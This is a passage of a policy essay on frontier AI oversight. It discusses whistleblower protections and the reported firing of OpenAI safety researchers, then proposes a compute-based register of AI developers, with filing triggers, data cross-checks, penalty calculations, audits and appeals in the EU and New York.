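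New York's original act had a section protecting staff, including contractors and subcontractors. The final version has none, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. Staff must instead rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any law. That should cover reports of a missing or false disclosure statement. If a danger breaks no law, the general law protects workers who report it only when it is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety.

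The European AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Developers' staff can use it to send documents through an encrypted channel without giving their names, and the Office can reply with questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general directive against punishing whistleblowers has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. People outside Europe can use the tool too, but the directive would be of little help in court to an engineer in California whose employer found out.

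The dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 are the most prominent recent test of how safe staff feel. On 9 October the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that it had fired them the previous week and that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

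The researchers give a different account. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

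OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote a letter on 29 October asking OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal.

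Without answers to those questions, outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company is entitled to keep some secrets, and employees who use disappearing messages can't easily show that they kept them. But a careful person might also use such messages to discuss a sensitive subject. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake.

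The case shows the risk of informal channels, but it isn't direct evidence about official ones, because none of the three is reported to have gone to a regulator. According to a summary in the National Law Review, Californian law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and authorised investigators. The list doesn't name outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer who doubts a compute figure would therefore have clearer legal protection writing to the attorney general than discussing it with a friend at a research group, although the friend would be better able to judge whether the doubt was reasonable.

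In their letter, the House members also cite a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. When OpenAI replied to an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August, it left the warnings out, so officials didn't hear of the problem from the company.

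When many people know that a figure is false, at least one of them may well report it, even if each is cautious. If 50 people know and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If a well-publicised dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting it, the overall chance falls to about 39 per cent. Both figures assume that the 50 people decide independently, which is unlikely among colleagues who saw the same three people lose their jobs.

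## A register designed to catch missing and false entries

Cloud invoices, outside estimates and tips from staff all miss some developers, but they don't all miss the same ones. A register that compares these sources with what developers declare should catch more than any one source alone. Whoever makes the comparison needs the legal power to collect the records and the skill to interpret them.

### Who should keep it

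A regulator has the strongest legal powers. The European AI Office can demand documents and fine a company that refuses. New York's office, DIGIT, is part of a financial regulator that has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. California relies on its emergency services agency instead.

Regulators are weaker on expertise. Spangler reports that DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to head compliance at an AI security company. That background prepares him well to check an ownership form, but less well to judge whether a cluster could have run at 20 per cent of its peak speed. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

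An export control agency such as BIS knows more about where chips go, has inspectors abroad and is used to keeping secrets. But its lists serve foreign policy, so a safety register there could be used as leverage in negotiations, as the Affiliates Rule was.

A technical institute would have the expertise to check entries. New York plans a centre that will test frontier systems, do research and train safety specialists, as Spangler reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). Its researchers could recalculate a declared compute figure. But such institutes often depend on developers' cooperation, and a developer may show less to an evaluator that can also fine it.

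An independent body such as Epoch AI is furthest from political pressure, but it can't compel anyone to answer, and developers have little reason to trust it with trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues also warn against handing official work to private organisations. They point to the credit rating agencies, whose ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and to Boeing, which did some of its own safety certification before a series of failures. They add that a government that outsources its register loses the chance to train its own experts.

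The regulator is best placed to keep the register, because a body that can't demand answers will mostly list willing companies. It should borrow staff from a technical institute, receive chip sales records from the export control agency, and let an independent body test how many developers it has missed. A few staff with security clearance would allow it to use secret intelligence, which a supporter of designation might say an ordinary regulator can't do.

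The staff who keep the register shouldn't also decide the largest penalties. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement where a monitoring system could also be used against the company it monitors. In New York's version of this split, DIGIT runs the register and only the Attorney General can seek the million-dollar penalties. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it.

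McKernon and colleagues would make the register national, since a city or state would struggle to enforce it. In the United States, the Commerce Department regulator proposed in the three federal bills would be the natural choice to keep it. New York's office would have to keep the register until Congress creates that regulator.

### Who has to file

Developers should have to file something well before they reach the threshold for the main duties. A reasonable trigger would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 3 × 10^25 in the United States, just under a third of the present thresholds. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of about three, so a model that appears to be at the threshold may be at only a third of it.

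A developer above the threshold would file a full entry. One between the trigger and the threshold would file a one-page statement, signed by a named executive, that none of its models is covered. The statement would give the compute used for its largest model, how it counted that compute, and any work it left out under an exemption, such as training a parent model for distillation.

The signed statement makes it easier to punish companies that file nothing. Suppose officials estimate from cloud records that such a company used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but accept that the estimate could be too high by a factor of three. They can't prove that the company crossed the European threshold, but they can show that it used at least 4 × 10^24 operations and so owed them a statement. An executive who would have kept quiet about a borderline model now has to either break a simple rule by not filing or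 sign a figure that an invoice could show to be false.

It also reduces a problem researchers had with New York City's hiring law, where they couldn't tell exempt employers from those breaking the law. If the office publishes the names of companies that have signed, outsiders can see which companies deny being covered and which have said nothing.

In New York, a developer that passes the compute test but earns less than $500 million would sign a similar statement about its revenue and provide a telephone number. In both places, the duty should depend on training a model, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

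Signing one page would add very little to the cost of reaching the new trigger of 3 × 10^24 operations, which is about $4 million in H100 rent at $2 an hour. Chilson would still object to another form for start-ups, as would some defenders of self-declaration. A more serious objection is that developers could stop just short of the trigger, as some do with any threshold. But a developer that would otherwise train up to 10^25 operations would have to give up 70 per cent of its compute to avoid signing the page, and few would find that worthwhile.

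### What an entry contains

The register needs enough detail for officials to compare an entry with other records, and most of that detail is of no use to the public.

| Field | What it is for | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and trading names, with a registration number | Identifying the company | Public |
| Status: covered, signed as not covered, listed by the office, or unverified | Showing who has filed and what the office doubts | Public |
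| Models on sale, and the training run each comes from | Telling new models from new versions | Public |
| Owners and anyone else with substantial control | Seeing through shell companies | Names public, home addresses confidential |
| Emergency contacts | Reaching the company | Confidential |
| Training compute, calculated from chips and from parameters and tokens | Checking the threshold | Range public, figures confidential |
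| Models that are not on sale | Finding internal systems | Confidential |
| Chip suppliers, cloud companies and data centre locations | Comparing with suppliers' reports | Confidential |
| Filings elsewhere, and an explanation of public claims about compute | Finding contradictions | Confidential |

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost all of this secret, letting the public check only whether a developer has registered a given model. They argue that a confidential register would meet less resistance and be quicker to set up. They also worry that publishing data centre locations could attract saboteurs, and that publishing details of a rival's training could speed up a race between developers. The table also keeps locations and exact figures confidential, but it publishes more about names and status because journalists and competitors can't point out a missing company if they can't see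 who has registered.

The field for training runs in a public register would show whether one model is the base for another. AIAL found that OpenAI had published a training-data summary for its model GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not owe a second summary if Luna is the base for Sol, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it is.

A public range, such as "above 10^25", gives independent researchers something to test without revealing the figure.

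Confidential fields also need legal protection from public records requests. In New York, incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The New York State Senate's published text of the section on disclosure statements contains no such exemption. The legislature should add one before DIGIT asks for compute figures.

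McKernon and colleagues would also give registered developers a logo to show to customers. That seems unwise, because customers could mistake the logo for official approval and start-ups would have another reason to exaggerate. A registration number would be enough for business customers to look a company up.

The office should issue the number automatically when a complete form arrives. Cloud companies could then refuse to rent a very large cluster to anyone without a number. This borrows the most effective feature of the older registers, which was that a company lost something it wanted if it didn't file. Officials would have no discretion to refuse a number, so they would lack what gives a licensing authority its power, though a critic would still call the number a licence.

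### Comparing the records

Four sources would go into the comparison:

- reports from cloud companies and chip dealers on their largest customers
- outside estimates of models and data centres
- filings in other jurisdictions
- what companies tell investors

Officials would first group all the records by owner, so that a developer that rents chips through one subsidiary and files through another appears as one organisation. Hao Global would have appeared as a buyer with huge orders, no AI models and a false address, which would have given officials a good reason to visit it.

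Next they would compare the figures, allowing for how rough each source is. Suppose a developer signs a statement that its largest model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, and a cloud company reports that it rented the developer 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations. Either the chips ran at about 16 per cent of peak, or they spent more than half of the time on other work, or the statement is false. The office can ask for the logs of those 60 days to find out which.

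The same comparison catches exaggeration, often more decisively. A developer can always blame a low figure on poor utilisation, but its chips cannot exceed their peak throughput. Suppose a start-up registers a model at 2 × 10^25 operations and its only known supplier reports 1,000 H100s for 60 days. Running at peak throughout, with the faster 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could have performed about 10^25 operations, half of what the start-up claims. If it used another supplier as well, it can name that supplier and the office can check.

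Statements to investors can expose false declarations to the office, and the register can expose false statements to investors. A company that tells shareholders about a cluster of 50,000 chips but tells the office about 5,000 should have to explain the difference. The other 45,000 may be on order. If they don't exist, the register entry may be accurate and the company may have misled its investors instead. The office should then pass the case to the securities regulator, and the law has to allow it to do so.

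The easiest check is against filings that another government has already collected. A company that has notified the European Commission of a model above 10^26 FLOP and has large sales in New York should also be on New York's list. Confidentiality rules can stop officials from sharing this information, though. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could share register entries through the same platform, but exchanges with the Commission would need a separate agreement.

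Every mismatch would lead to a letter asking the company to explain it within, say, 30 days. If the company didn't answer, the office could mark it "unverified" or list it as a covered developer without its consent. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. A domestic law can do the same, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would do best to ignore the letter.

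Some supporters of designation would find 30 days too long, because a developer could delete its logs in that time, so the first letter should order the developer to preserve its records. Cloud companies would object to the work of reporting, but they would send only names, chips and hours from their billing records.

### What better detection does to the penalty

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 20 covered developers, and four of them don't file. Supplier reports reveal 80 per cent of the missing ones, which is 3.2 on average. Outside observation reveals half of the remaining 0.8, or another 0.4. The office therefore finds 3.6 of the four on average, a detection rate of 90 per cent.

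Suppose each developer gains €20 million by hiding. A penalty must exceed €200 million to deter developers if the chance of having to pay it is 10 per cent, but about €22 million is enough if the chance is 90 per cent.

Whether Europe's present fines would work depends on that difference. The maximum fine reaches €22 million for a company with a turnover of about €740 million, but €200 million only at a turnover of about €6.7 billion. New York's penalties of about $1.4 million for a first year, plus unpaid fees, would be far too low even at 90 per cent.

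The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, so that outside observation is as likely to find a developer that suppliers miss as any other. This is probably too optimistic, because a laboratory that owns its data centre and publishes nothing is hard to find through either source. If observation reveals only 10 per cent of the developers that suppliers miss, the overall detection rate falls to 82 per cent and the penalty needed for deterrence rises to about €24 million.

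That change looks small because it is an average across developers. A developer faces only the chance that outsiders will notice it if it knows that no supplier will report it. If that chance is 50 per cent, the penalty has to exceed €40 million, and if it is 10 per cent, €200 million again. Matching makes it much easier to deter developers that rent their chips, but it may do almost nothing to deter the most secretive ones.

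Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If the office finds 90 per cent of non-filers but lets half off with a warning, a non-filer's chance of paying is 45 per cent, and the penalty has to double to about €44 million. Even with a 90 per cent detection rate, the chance that the office finds all four is only about two in three.

### Audits, corrections and appeals

Matching finds entries that contradict other records, so it misses a false entry that agrees with them. The office should also audit a random fifth of entries each year, including companies' statements that they aren't covered. Over five years each company would have a 67 per cent chance of being audited at least once. The office would choose the auditors and pay them from the fees, to avoid the problem found in Gujarat.

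The office should take a second random sample, of large data centres rather than developers. Inspectors would ask who had used the chips over the past year and look for those customers in the register. If they visited 20 sites and found three unregistered developers, the office would learn that the register had a serious gap.

If a company corrects its own entry, the office could copy the EPA's policy and recover only what the company had saved. In the example above, a developer that hid and then confessed would give back the €20 million it had saved. If the penalty is €30 million and there is a 90 per cent chance of paying it, staying silent costs €27 million on average, so confessing is cheaper. At the bare minimum penalty of €22 million, the two would cost about the same, so the penalty has to be somewhat higher for the amnesty to work. A developer that thinks it has only a 10 per cent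 chance of being found still won't confess.

The amnesty could be wider at the start. McKernon and colleagues suggest waiting six to twelve months before customers have to check that a model is registered. Companies could file late without a penalty during the same period.

If the office lists a company against the company's will, the company needs a quick way to object. It should see the evidence, except anything that would identify a whistleblower, and have 30 days to answer before its name is published. If it still disagrees, it should be able to appeal to a tribunal outside the office on the ground that the listing was wrong from the start. Neither the European reassessment procedure nor the Entity List's voting rules would suit a company that may have been listed only because somebody confused it with another company of the same name.

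A listed company's duties should continue during its appeal, because otherwise developers would appeal to gain time. Companies will dislike this, but requiring the tribunal to decide within two or three months would reduce the harm to those that were wrongly listed.

### What Europe and New York lack

Both existing schemes have some of these parts, though seldom the same ones.

| Part | European Union | New York |
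|---|---|---|
| Statement from developers just below the threshold | No | No |
| Compute figure | Usually | Not in the statute |
| Owners | Not in the notice rules | Yes |
| Developers that train only for internal use | Probably not | Yes, if large |
| Reports from chip or cloud suppliers | No | No |
| Public list | Required, but apparently not published | Required from January 2027 |
| Listing without consent | Yes | No |
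| Random audits of entries | No | No |
| Lower penalty for correcting an entry | No fixed rule | No |
| Appeal | Reassessment after six months, or the courts | Hearing before a penalty |

Europe's scheme is stronger once the AI Office suspects a particular model, because the Office doesn't need the provider's consent to act. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance dialogues as the Office's "first tool of choice", so a provider that corrects a mistake may well escape a fine. But the provider can't count on that, and a published discount on fines would give it a clearer reason to come forward.

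New York's scheme is better at identifying who is behind a company. Its main weakness is that DIGIT receives almost nothing it can check the form against. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office, but must include the date and a short description. Someone who knows of an unregistered laboratory that hasn't had an incident would have nothing to enter. The Attorney General's whistleblower portal for technology workers, which Spangler mentions, is a better place for such a tip.

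DIGIT could fix part of this without the legislature, by using its power to add to the disclosure statement. It could ask large developers to list their models, compute, suppliers and foreign filings in the first renewal, or sooner. It would probably need an amendment to the law before it could demand a signed statement from a company outside the definition of a large frontier developer, or reports from a cloud company that trains no models.

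The European Commission could likewise publish its list of models now and announce that it will examine a random selection of notices each year. Imposing a duty on developers below the threshold, or on the companies that rent them chips, would probably require a change to the AI Act.
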